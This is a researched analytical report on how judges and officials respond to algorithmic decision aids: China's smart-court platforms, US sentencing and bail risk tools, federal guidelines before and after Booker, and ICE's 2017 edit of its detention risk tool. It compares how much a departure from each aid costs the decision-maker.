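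The report cites a paper by Xu Jianfeng, who headed the information center of the Supreme People's Court. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen's South China Morning Post article on the same paper, states that AI has a role in every verdict. The paper itself, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), is a systems engineering paper about connecting tens of thousands of separate court systems. It describes software that recommends laws and similar cases, helps draft documents and corrects errors in them, and it states that these applications reach the desktops of all judges. It mentions no duty to consult AI or to explain rejecting its recommendations.

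Press coverage also gave a larger figure for the work saved. Xu and colleagues wrote that the system could reduce judges' clerical work by more than 30 percent, while Chen reported a cut of more than a third in their average workload.

The Supreme People's Court's own AI policy also contains no general rule of the kind that EurAsian Times described. The court's opinions of December 2022 include a right to decline AI assistance, which would make no sense if the law obliged judges to consult AI. The claim probably exaggerates real but narrower duties, such as the duty to search for similar cases in certain situations. Some courts also require judges to give reasons for a deviation. CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, described a deviation alert that would require the judge to explain any inconsistency with earlier cases. Judges in some courts may therefore have to explain a departure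 from past judgments in some cases, without being required to consult AI in every case.

### What official policy promises

The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions called for courts to have a largely complete system of AI applications by 2025 and high-level support for the whole judicial process by 2030. The opinions also contain a principle of "assisted adjudication", which Zheng quotes in part. Under this principle, AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges must always make the decision, and they bear the responsibility for it.

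The same article allows courts to use AI results as a reference when supervising and managing trials. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) reports both points, and adds that the software will detect irregularities in how judges handle cases. So although judges do not have to obey the software under this policy, it does not protect them from a superior who cites the software's output.

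The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle to the national legislature in March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that AI must remain assistive, that courts should develop it prudently, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The principle assigns blame as well as power. A judge who is held responsible for mistakes for life has a strong reason to reject bad advice from the software. But if superiors also discourage rejecting it, the judge remains responsible for a decision that others helped to shape. Xu and Dean call this danger accountability laundering.

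Courts have expanded their use of AI in the meantime. In June 2024, Shenzhen introduced a system that assists with civil, administrative and criminal cases from start to finish. In September 2026, Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* ("Shenzhen Builds World's First AI-Assisted Trial System") reported that the system had helped with more than 600,000 cases. The Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform, and 23 lower courts in 11 provinces are testing them.

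In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court held two meetings on draft rules for AI-assisted adjudication. Its announcement, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* ("Judges Lead, Technology Assists, Quality and Efficiency Improve"), describes a large language model that the court trained on laws, judicial interpretations and many cases. The participants, who included legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials from central departments, agreed that judges must lead and that courts must not sacrifice quality for efficiency. Legal Daily's *听取各方面意见 规范人工智能辅助审判工作* ("Hearing All Views to Regulate AI-Assisted Adjudication") reports that one suggestion was to consult more frontline judges about the draft.

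### Who holds the settings?

If trial judges lose power to these systems, the Supreme People's Court does not automatically gain it. Xu and colleagues explain that budget rules require the top court and local courts to fund their systems separately, so each court has largely built and run its own. Yibin, for example, wrote its own checklists and set its own levels of sensitivity. During this period, local courts configured many tools that critics describe as instruments of central control.

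The top court's influence came from connecting the systems. It set technical standards, promoted successful local software nationwide and gathered data on almost every case in the country. From 2017 it scored courts on their progress, and the national average rose from 72 to 88 in three years before stricter criteria lowered it to 84. These powers let it see what lower courts were doing and reward them for adopting its preferred tools, but it did not control every warning a judge received.

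The new national platform could change this. One participant in the November meetings praised the plan to embed the case database and a legal question-and-answer service in the AI system, so that people in different regions would receive equal justice. If every court uses the same model, whoever maintains it can alter the advice that judges receive throughout China. The pilot covers only 23 courts so far, and the draft rules could still limit that power.

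The systems let provincial high courts monitor the courts below them. Jiangxi's platform, for example, lets the High Court track reversed judgments and overdue cases across the province and use the data in appraisals. Local court leaders get early warning of sensitive cases, but they must also respond, and their responses are recorded.

Technology companies have a less visible role. Zheng argues that they now process data, control procedure and take part in judging, even though courts hired them only for technical help. In Hefei, a court and the company iFlytek set up a joint center whose staff schedule hearings and deliver documents electronically. Another company, Beijing Huayu, equipped more than 5,000 courtrooms, which produce over 20,000 hours of recordings a day. iFlytek earned 728 million yuan from its legal and public-security business in 2023.

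Zheng writes that judges do not have to follow the software but feel strong pressure to, because it looks scientific and neutral. The companies that supply it decide how it works, and courts often lack the expertise to check. Wu and Lin also found that claims of trade secrecy hide the algorithms from outsiders. Zheng warns that a supplier could build its own interests or its engineers' prejudices into a product, though the article documents no Chinese case of this. For now, the concern that courts depend on their suppliers is better supported, since a court that cannot examine its software does not fully control it, even if the platform carries the court's name. A model that the Supreme People's Court understood and maintained itself would reduce that dependence but concentrate control at the top.

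### Do the platforms also restrain court leaders?

The supervision platforms can also be read more favorably, as protecting honest judges from corrupt superiors and keeping leaders and local officials out of ordinary cases. Before the reforms, a leader could tell a judge how to decide a case and leave no trace, and local officials could pressure the leader. On a platform like Yibin's, the leader can supervise only by choosing from a list, and a higher court can later find out what the leader did and when. A leader who oversteps may have to answer to the Party's disciplinary body.

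Research on the duty to record interventions partly supports this reading. Papagianneas cites studies that found the duty alone made leaders hesitate to intervene. Other researchers found that leaders in the courts they surveyed avoided making records, even of lawful interventions. Leaders have great influence over judges' careers, so they could dissuade judges from recording interventions. Judges also had their own reason to stay silent, because a record might trigger an investigation that damaged everyone involved.

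Software can fix part of this problem by automatically recording what a leader does on the platform, so nobody needs the courage to write the record themselves. But it cannot record what a leader says to a judge in person. Yibin prohibited oral instructions, whereas the national guidance of 2021 did not expressly do so. The platforms are therefore likely to work best against leaders who intervene through official channels, and those leaders may not be the worst offenders.

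Restraining leaders also does not necessarily give judges more freedom. A platform that reports both leaders and judges to the next court up can reduce local corruption while giving higher courts more say in sensitive cases. Papagianneas argues that this is the purpose, because it lets the Party intervene where its interests are at stake while preventing local officials from intervening for their own ends.

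A trial judge with a routine case probably has more power now than before 2014, when leaders could hold back a judgment until it satisfied them. A judge with a sensitive or unusual case has probably lost some of the power gained in the first years of the reform, because superiors learn of the case sooner and can demand an explanation. The rules and platform designs are good evidence of this loss, and Luo's interviews also support it, but nobody has yet shown how many judgments changed as a result.

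## Why could American judges ignore their risk tools but not their sentencing guidelines?

Chinese courts tie decision aids to supervision and appraisal. American legislatures have mostly provided risk tools and let judges decide how much to use them. A risk tool scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and often adds a recommendation. Judges also have sentencing guidelines, which turn the offense and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended range of months. Judges have mostly followed the guidelines and often disregarded the risk tools, although both usually work by adding up points. Virginia is a good place to compare them because its judges receive both on the same form.

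### Virginia turns a prison budget into a cut-off

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. *Assessing Risk*, an article on the state's reforms, explains that the prison system faced a fiscal "collapse" unless fewer nonviolent offenders went to prison. The legislature told its new Sentencing Commission to develop a risk tool and study whether 25 percent of nonviolent felony offenders could go into alternative programs. According to *Risk Assessment*, a guide to the tool, the Commission took this to mean 25 percent of those who would otherwise be incarcerated.

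*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the target became a score. The Commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years, and gave each fact points. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations added only 9. Gender, employment and marital status also counted. The Commission then set the cut-off to pick out the lowest-scoring quarter.

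The tool went into use across the state in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent record and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. If an offender scored below the cut-off, the cover page of the judge's form had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This meant probation or, for someone facing more than a year in prison, possibly a shorter term in jail. Researchers call this diversion.

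### Sentences moved, but the total did not

Stevenson and Doleac first compared offenders on either side of the cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. Those just above it, who had no tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

Stevenson and Doleac's second comparison covered sentencing as a whole. They looked at how sentences changed between the two years before the tool arrived and the two years after, both for eligible offenders and for offenders the tool did not cover. They found no net effect on the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organization, judges diverted 34 percent of eligible offenders before the tool went statewide and 33 percent afterwards.

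An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose judges used to divert 34 of every 100 eligible offenders, 18 of the 50 with low scores and 16 of the 50 with higher ones. Once they have the tool, they divert 22 of the low scorers but only 11 of the others, because they take a missing tick as a warning, and the total falls to 33. The legislature wanted the tick to make judges more lenient and did not plan for what judges would infer from its absence.

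This may also explain a more favorable account of the same tool. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports on a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Total incarceration could still have stayed the same if offenders without a recommendation received harsher sentences.

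Crime could still have fallen if judges had locked up more dangerous people in place of less dangerous ones. But Stevenson and Doleac's working paper estimated that the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

A second Virginia tool had the opposite of its intended effect. From 2001 the state scored people convicted of sex offenses, and a high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. People just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. But the average sentence for rape fell by roughly 24 percent, apparently because judges became much more lenient toward people with low scores. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that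 they felt more comfortable releasing someone when they could cite a low score as a second opinion. These statements are better evidence than Albright had from Kentucky for the explanation that tools protect judges from blame, because they come from judges who used such a tool.

### Why Virginia's judges departed from the advice

In the period Stevenson and Doleac studied, judges followed the recommendation to divert in 44 percent of cases. The rate was still similar in 2016, when the tool rated 46 percent of assessed offenders low risk and 42 percent of those received an alternative sentence. Judges differed greatly in how often they followed the recommendation.

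Their departures were systematic. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that if judges had always followed the tool, offenders under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older offenders. The actual increase was 4 points. The discretion that protected young people also allowed racial disparity. Among offenders with the same risk score, guideline recommendation and judge, an appendix to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) reports that the young received sentences about 23 percent shorter than the rest, and Black offenders received sentences about 12 percent longer than others.

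Risk tools were sometimes disregarded before a case reached the judge. Only about 70 percent of offenders who seemed eligible had a risk assessment, partly because the researchers defined eligibility too broadly. The Commission's staff said an assessment was less likely when the prosecutor and the defense had already agreed on a sentence. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors often had a part in what was counted as the judge's decision.

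The tool's influence also appeared to fade with time. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk tools can carry out a reform unless judges face "a meaningful penalty" for departing from the recommendations.

### Pennsylvania's unread box

Pennsylvania's legislature called for a sentencing risk tool in 2010, and the state's judges received one in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties about the tool. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it changing a decision. One judge refused to believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

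The tool gave judges little information because the state's Sentencing Commission had removed its most disputed features. The Commission had received more than 100 submissions, most of them hostile, and a common objection was that the tool would worsen racial bias. An early version showed judges the defendant's risk score and how it compared with other people's. The final version showed only "Additional Information" if the risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. "Additional Information" was a recommendation to order a background report on the defendant. Most judges already had a fixed habit of ordering or not ordering these reports, and nearly half thought they learned little from them. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail.

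Distrust of statistics does not explain this well, since slightly more than half of the judges supported using risk tools somewhere in the criminal process, and many wanted more data. With few exceptions, they also said that they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines. These are self-reports, and only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. But judges who volunteer for an interview about a risk tool probably know more about it than their colleagues, so judges as a whole may ignore the tool even more than the interviews suggest. The Commission's own analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

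### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment is a widely used risk tool for pretrial release decisions. It scores defendants on nine facts, mostly from their criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Because clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, this was close to random assignment.

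The first 12 months produced 1,891 usable cases. The judge released defendants without cash bail in 705 of the 943 cases without the tool and in 705 of the 948 cases with it.

The tool had some influence on the judge despite the identical counts. In a later analysis of interim data, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. Changes toward bail must have roughly canceled changes away from it. The judge still went against the tool in about three cases in ten, usually to be more lenient.

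Overriding the tool seems to have been sensible. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following them every time would have led to more unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it also did worse than the judge. The trial covered a single county, and models have advanced since, so the results may not hold for other judges or newer software.

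### Overrides, and what an election does to them

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) reached a less favorable conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges responded to their tool, and release rates fell sharply at the score where its advice changed from release to detain. But they also overrode it often, rejecting 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

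A judge who overrides a tool may simply prefer to release more people, which is not an error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical tool that released the same share of defendants, and measured how many of those released missed court or were arrested again. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin flip. The other 10 percent beat the tool, apparently by making good use of facts it did not have. A ban on overrides would therefore have improved most judges' predictions but worsened those of the best judges.

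Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. The rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the added severity brought little visible benefit. The tool was presumably no more informative in election season, but releasing someone it had marked as dangerous had become politically riskier for the judge.

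Interviews suggest that judges are aware of using scores this way. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, while managing pressures that included public scrutiny. Judges who are free to ignore a score can also cite it when convenient, and whoever sets the cut-off determines when the score can serve as an excuse.

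### How federal guidelines came to bind

Federal judges had far less freedom under their sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Until 2005 the guideline range was binding. A judge could depart from it only because of a circumstance that the US Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered, and had to state the reason. Prosecutors could appeal a sentence below the range, and defendants could appeal one above it.

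The guidelines' hold on trial judges depended on how strictly appeal courts reviewed departures from them. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges' decisions to depart. Congress reversed this in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, a law mainly about crimes against children, which required appeal courts to examine departures afresh. The chief judge of each district had to send the Sentencing Commission the documents for every sentence, including the written reasons, and congressional committees could ask to see them. The Act also ordered the Commission to make downward departures rarer.

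According to the Commission's figures, the share of sentences within the guideline range rose from about 65 percent in 2002 to about 72 percent in the first part of fiscal year 2004. Most of the rest were departures that prosecutors had requested, often to reward defendants for cooperating. Judges went below the range on their own initiative in only about 5 percent of cases.

In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because facts that only a judge had found could raise the maximum sentence. It therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and explain a sentence outside it, but appeal courts ask only whether the sentence is reasonable. Within a year, the share of sentences inside the range had fallen to about 62 percent, and judges were going below it on their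 own initiative in about 12 percent of cases. By the mid-2010s, they were doing so in about 20 percent.

Differences between judges grew as well. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, a 2014 article by Crystal Yang, one of the three bail researchers, linked almost 400,000 federal defendants to the judges who sentenced them. It found that the differences had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding system, so some of the earlier judges may have kept following them out of habit. Prosecutors also contributed to the differences by choosing when to bring charges that carry mandatory minimum sentences. The Commission's 2019 study of 30 cities found that, in most of them, a sentence had come to depend more on which judge in the courthouse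 imposed it.

Bail decisions in Houston show how much judges with wide discretion can differ. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, matched similar cases among more than 22,000 that magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. A single magistrate gave the same ruling in similar cases 76 percent of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. The cases were similar only in their recorded facts, so some of the disagreement may reflect details missing from the data.

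### What a departure costs

The simplest difference between the two instruments is what happens after a judge says no.

| Instrument | If the judge departs | How judges responded |
|---|---|---|
| Federal guidelines, 2003–04 | Written reasons, a report to the Commission, fresh review on appeal | About 72 percent of sentences within the range |
| Federal guidelines, 2005 | Written reasons, a report, lighter review on appeal | About 62 percent within the range |
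| Virginia's guidelines | Written reasons; from 2009, compliance counts at reappointment | About 80 percent compliance |
| Virginia's diversion advice | Nothing | Followed in 44 percent of cases |
| Wisconsin's bail tool | Nothing | Followed in about 70 percent of cases |
| Pennsylvania's risk tool | Nothing | No corresponding change in reports ordered |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. A judge who chooses between two options will agree with a tool fairly often by chance, and the federal figures count a lenient sentence as a departure even when prosecutors requested it.

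Virginia gives the fairest comparison because the judges, the defendants and the form are the same for the guidelines and the risk tool. A Virginia judge who goes outside the guideline range must justify it in writing. When the tool recommended diversion, a tick on the form added a second acceptable outcome alongside that range. If the guidelines suggested two years in prison and the tool suggested probation, either sentence complied, so the judge could ignore the tool without a written explanation. Judges followed the guidelines nearly twice as often as the tool.

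The duty to explain may not be the only reason judges followed the guidelines more closely than the risk tool. Virginia's guidelines drew heavily on judges' past sentences, so many judges would have sentenced within the range anyway. The guidelines also rest on the crime and the criminal record, which judges accept as grounds for punishment, whereas the tool asked them to treat youth as a reason for prison. Practical obstacles also mattered. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges diverted more low-risk offenders where counties offered an alternative such as mental health treatment.

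Federal judges complied with their sentencing guidelines because the law required it and a higher court could undo their sentences. Job security does not explain the contrast. Federal judges serve for life, while Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and Pennsylvania's judges face elections. If judges obeyed out of fear of losing office, federal judges should have been the hardest to bind. Elections can make judges follow a tool, as in the mid-Atlantic city, but only when voters are likely to punish the decisions it advises against.

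Having to report their reasons seems to have constrained judges less than the threat of appeal. After *Booker*, federal courts still had to send their reasons to the Sentencing Commission, yet departures rose. But the ruling changed both the judge's legal duty and the standard of appeal, so the figures don't show the effect of either change alone. Compliance with Virginia's voluntary guidelines was high even though judges faced no threat of reversal. Requiring written reasons may be enough when the recommended sentence is close to what judges already want to impose, but a legislature that wants a different sentence probably needs a stronger sanction.

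### Were the tools simply uninformative?

A rival explanation is that judges ignored the risk tools because the tools gave them little useful information. Virginia's tool fits this explanation well. Given one offender who went on to commit another felony and one who did not, it scored the first higher 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model with many more facts, which reached only 59 percent. They consider the tool sound, and think it performed poorly because it covered only people convicted of similar, minor offenses, who are hard to tell apart. A judge could reasonably have found it of little use.

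But this explanation does not account for why judges followed the guidelines, which predict nothing and rest on facts the judge already has. It also does not fit the mid-Atlantic city, where judges frequently overrode a tool that predicted better than most of them did. Weak information gives judges a reason to disregard advice, but whether they act on it depends on the consequences they would face.

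The American record also comes from old technology. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Most of the tools are checklists based on long-established statistics, and the review identified only one real use of advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board. Courts have placed few limits on risk tools, even after a defendant challenged the use of one in Wisconsin in *State v. Loomis* (2016), so legislatures are free to try better ones. Current AI could read the whole case file and might identify the facts that the best judges use. More judges might then follow its advice because they found it convincing.

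If Virginia's legislature had wanted judges to obey its 2002 risk checklist, it could have kept the checklist and changed one rule, so that sending a low-risk offender to prison counted as a departure and required written reasons from the judge.

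## What happened when an immigration agency rewrote its own tool?

In 2012 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports noncitizens, introduced a tool that advises its officers whether to detain someone whose deportation case is pending. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could make. The law did not change, and officers could still release the same people as before, but they released about half as many.

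### What the tool was for

Immigration detention is civil, so the government may not use it as punishment. Evans and Koulish (2020) explain in *Manipulating Risk* that the Supreme Court has allowed it as a way to keep people from endangering the public or missing their hearings. Congress requires ICE to detain some groups, such as people with certain convictions. ICE can release the rest, detain them unless they pay a bond, or detain them without bond. Detainees can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but a hearing can take weeks to arrange and many detainees have no lawyer, so ICE's first decision is often final.

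The Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) was supposed to tie this choice to risk. Officials said it would make decisions more transparent and more consistent across ICE's 24 field offices, and help keep sick, pregnant and other vulnerable people out of detention. Advocates for immigrants hoped it would reduce detention overall. By the end of January 2013 ICE had introduced it nationwide, and it guided decisions for 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

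### From an arrest to a recommendation

An assessment took the following steps:

1. An officer updated ICE's databases, interviewed the person and recorded any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness.
2. The software checked whether the law required detention.
3. It added up points for criminal history and rated the person's risk to public safety as low, medium or high.
4. It rated the risk of flight in the same way, adding points for signs such as having no stable address and subtracting them for ties such as a family.
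5. It combined the two ratings into one of four outputs: release, detain with bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine".
6. The officer agreed or disagreed in writing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

A supervisor who overrode a recommendation had to explain why. The result "Supervisor to determine" made no recommendation, so the supervisor could choose either way without giving reasons. Neither the detained person nor the immigration judge saw the tool's result.

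### One driver, four answers

An invented case shows how the scoring worked and how ICE's edits changed it. Police stop a woman for driving without a license, an offense she was also convicted of the year before. She has a lawyer and has lived for a year at the same address with her child, who is a US citizen. No other scoring factor applies to her.

In 2013, each of her driving offenses added 2 points, for a total of 4, the most a person could have and still count as a low risk to public safety. Her flight score started at zero. She lost 2 points for having a child who was a citizen and 1 each for living with family, having a settled address and having a lawyer. Her total of −5 was just low enough to count as a low flight risk. The tool recommended release only if both risks were low, so it would have recommended releasing her.

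| Version | Public safety | Flight risk | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 points, low | −5 points, low | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 points, medium | −10 points, low | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015, if she came to the US in 2010 | 0 points, low | −3 points, low | Release |
| February 2015, if she crossed the border illegally in March 2014 | 0 points, low | 11 points, high | Supervisor to determine |

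In January 2014 ICE lowered the limit for a low public safety risk from 4 points to 3, which moved this driver to medium. It also gave family ties more weight, so the tool became more favorable to people with strong ties and no criminal record.

In February 2015 ICE stopped counting most traffic offenses but added 14 points for flight risk to the score of anyone who had entered illegally after January 1, 2014. Nine points were enough for a high rating. The date came from the Obama administration's enforcement priorities, which targeted recent arrivals. Evans and Koulish object that being a priority for deportation does not make a person likely to flee. The tool already measured ties directly, which may be weaker among recent arrivals. The new version also no longer counted whether someone had absconded before.

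The same edit removed bond from the tool's outputs. In New York, ICE set a bond in 14 percent of cases in 2014 but only once in 2016, while detention without bond rose from 60 to 94 percent. ICE's enforcement priorities had also changed, so the edit may not account for the whole increase. Still, New York's overall figures shifted more in this period than they did in 2017.

### Editing the tool to match its users

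ICE treated overrides as a sign that the tool needed fixing. In February 2013 supervisors were rejecting a quarter of its recommendations. Some overrides exposed faults in the tool. The most common kind involved people in fast-track deportation, for whom the tool recommended bond although the law required detention. Other overrides reflected local custom. Some field offices never offered bond to people arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. The designers planned to bring the tool's scoring of drunk driving into line with existing ICE policy instead of telling these offices to follow the tool.

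In a January 2014 memo, ICE headquarters told field offices that the new scoring would bring recommendations closer to the decisions officers were making, and so reduce overrides. Evans and Koulish obtained the design documents and found no sign that ICE had checked whether people with low scores later committed crimes or absconded.

Adjusting a tool to its users can do harm when they disagree with it more often in one direction than the other. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, found this imbalance in 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, officers objected in 20 percent of cases that the tool rated a low risk to public safety, but in only 2 percent of those it rated high. The easiest way to reduce objections was therefore to rate fewer people as low risk.

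Officers also objected more often just after the ICE officers' union announced its endorsement of Donald Trump for president in late September 2016. They had been objecting in about 26 percent of low-risk cases on average, but they objected in 44 percent the day after the announcement and 53 percent the day after that. The increase was brief, and the statistical evidence linking it to the endorsement is modest. But the scoring had not changed that week, so the tool cannot have caused the increase.

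### The edit of June 2017

By 2017 the RCA could recommend release, recommend detention without bond, or refer the case to a supervisor. After June 5 it could only recommend detention or refer the case. It referred cases about two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) uses this sudden change as a natural experiment, meaning an event that happens to create the conditions of a test. People ICE arrested just before June 5 should have been much like those it arrested just after, except that they were assessed with a different version of the software. An abrupt change in decisions on that date would therefore suggest that the software caused it.

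The share of people whom ICE released, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool was now recommending detention for people it would previously have referred or recommended for release. If they had been relying on their own judgment of each case, the override rate would have risen much more. Hausman found that supervisors counteracted even this small rise by becoming more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the tool's advice.

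Before the edit, officials had rejected release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers followed a risk tool's detention advice so completely, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain it. Protection from blame could also play a part. Headquarters could therefore use the tool to increase detention much more easily than to reduce it, and restoring the release option would probably not have doubled releases.

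### What the comparison can isolate

Comparing cases on either side of a date removes the influence of anything that changes slowly, such as officers' attitudes or the mix of people ICE arrests, but not of another change that began the same day. If headquarters had sent out the new version with an instruction to detain more people, that instruction could have caused some of the drop.

The edit also changed several features of the tool at once, so Hausman cannot separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. The data contain no demographic information, so the study cannot show whether the edit affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

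The cut in referrals probably mattered as much as the removal of the release recommendation. Officials had followed well under half of the tool's release recommendations, so losing them could not alone have reduced releases by 5 percentage points unless the tool had been recommending release in more than 10 percent of all cases. In New York it recommended release in about 5 percent of cases between January 2013 and June 2017, though the share was probably higher toward the end. National figures from early 2013 also suggest that most people were released without a recommendation from the tool. It recommended release for less than 1 percent of people, but supervisors released 10 percent.

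### Officers had already become harsher

ICE rewrote the tool during a wider change in policy. In January 2017 President Trump signed an executive order on immigration enforcement, and in February the Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, studied 33,413 cases from ICE's New York office. Among people whom the tool rated a low risk to public safety, supervisors overrode about 15 percent of recommendations in February 2017 and almost 40 percent in May. The override rate fell quickly in June, after the edit.

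That fall could have happened without supervisors coming to agree with the tool, because a supervisor who wants to detain a low-risk person has nothing to override once the tool has stopped recommending release. The Intercept (2020) reported that the New York office departed from the tool less than 1 percent of the time after 2017, which is weak evidence of agreement for the same reason.

A gradual decline cannot explain the sudden national drop that Hausman found, but it could have brought releases to the same level later without the edit. If the release rate had already been falling by half a percentage point a month, it would have gone from 10 to 5 percent by April 2018 anyway, and the edit would have brought the change forward by ten months.

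Koulish and Evans argue that officers in effect trained the algorithm by overriding it until ICE changed it. The 2014 memo is direct evidence that this had happened before. For 2017 they rely on the timing, which would also fit if officers and software designers were both responding to the new administration's policy.

### Did the tool drive practice or record it?

The clearest evidence that practice changed before the tool did concerns New Yorkers whom the tool rated low on both risks. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a statement for a lawsuit against ICE, counts the tool's recommendations and officials' decisions for this group.

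| Year | People rated low on both risks | Tool recommended release | Tool left the decision to a supervisor | ICE released | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 179 | 35% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 47 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 33 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 5 | 97% |

At most 33 of the 148 release recommendations in 2017 led to a release, so supervisors were rejecting most of them while the tool could still recommend release. In 2018 the tool made no recommendation in 144 of the 163 cases. Supervisors still released only five people, so they detained most of the others without a recommendation from the tool to do so.

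The edit made detention easier for these supervisors. Before June 2017, a supervisor who detained someone the tool recommended releasing had to write a justification. After the edit, the tool referred most such cases to the supervisor without a recommendation, and the supervisor could detain the person without explaining why. The records then contained fewer disagreements with the tool, although the decisions had become harsher.

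Hausman stated in his declaration that the change in the tool's recommendations had brought about the change in New York's decisions. The table supports this only in part, because detention of low-risk people was already rising. The national study is better evidence that the tool influenced decisions, because releases halved at a single date, which a gradually spreading habit would not have caused. The tool probably had the most effect in cases it used to refer and now recommended for detention. Koulish and Evans's figures cover only New York, and officers elsewhere may not have become harsher before June. Most likely, ICE edited the tool to fit what its leaders and many of its officers already wanted, and the edit then changed the decisions of officials who would otherwise have kept releasing people.

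### The New York lawsuit

In early 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders brought a class action against ICE's New York office. They alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed a secret policy of refusing release and bond to nearly everyone it arrested, even people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Among other claims, they argued that the policy violated immigration law and the constitutional right to due process. According to the court's summary in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the government mainly replied that no such policy existed.

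Hausman, who had been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until July 2019, analyzed ICE's data for the plaintiffs. *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, NYCLU's summary of the case, states that the share of low-risk people granted release fell from about 47 percent before June 2017 to 3 percent afterwards. The declaration shows that these figures are not quite comparable, because the 47 percent includes both the 40 percent whom ICE released outright and the 7 percent who could leave on bond, while the 3 percent excludes bond. With bond included in both periods, the share fell from 47 to 4 percent.

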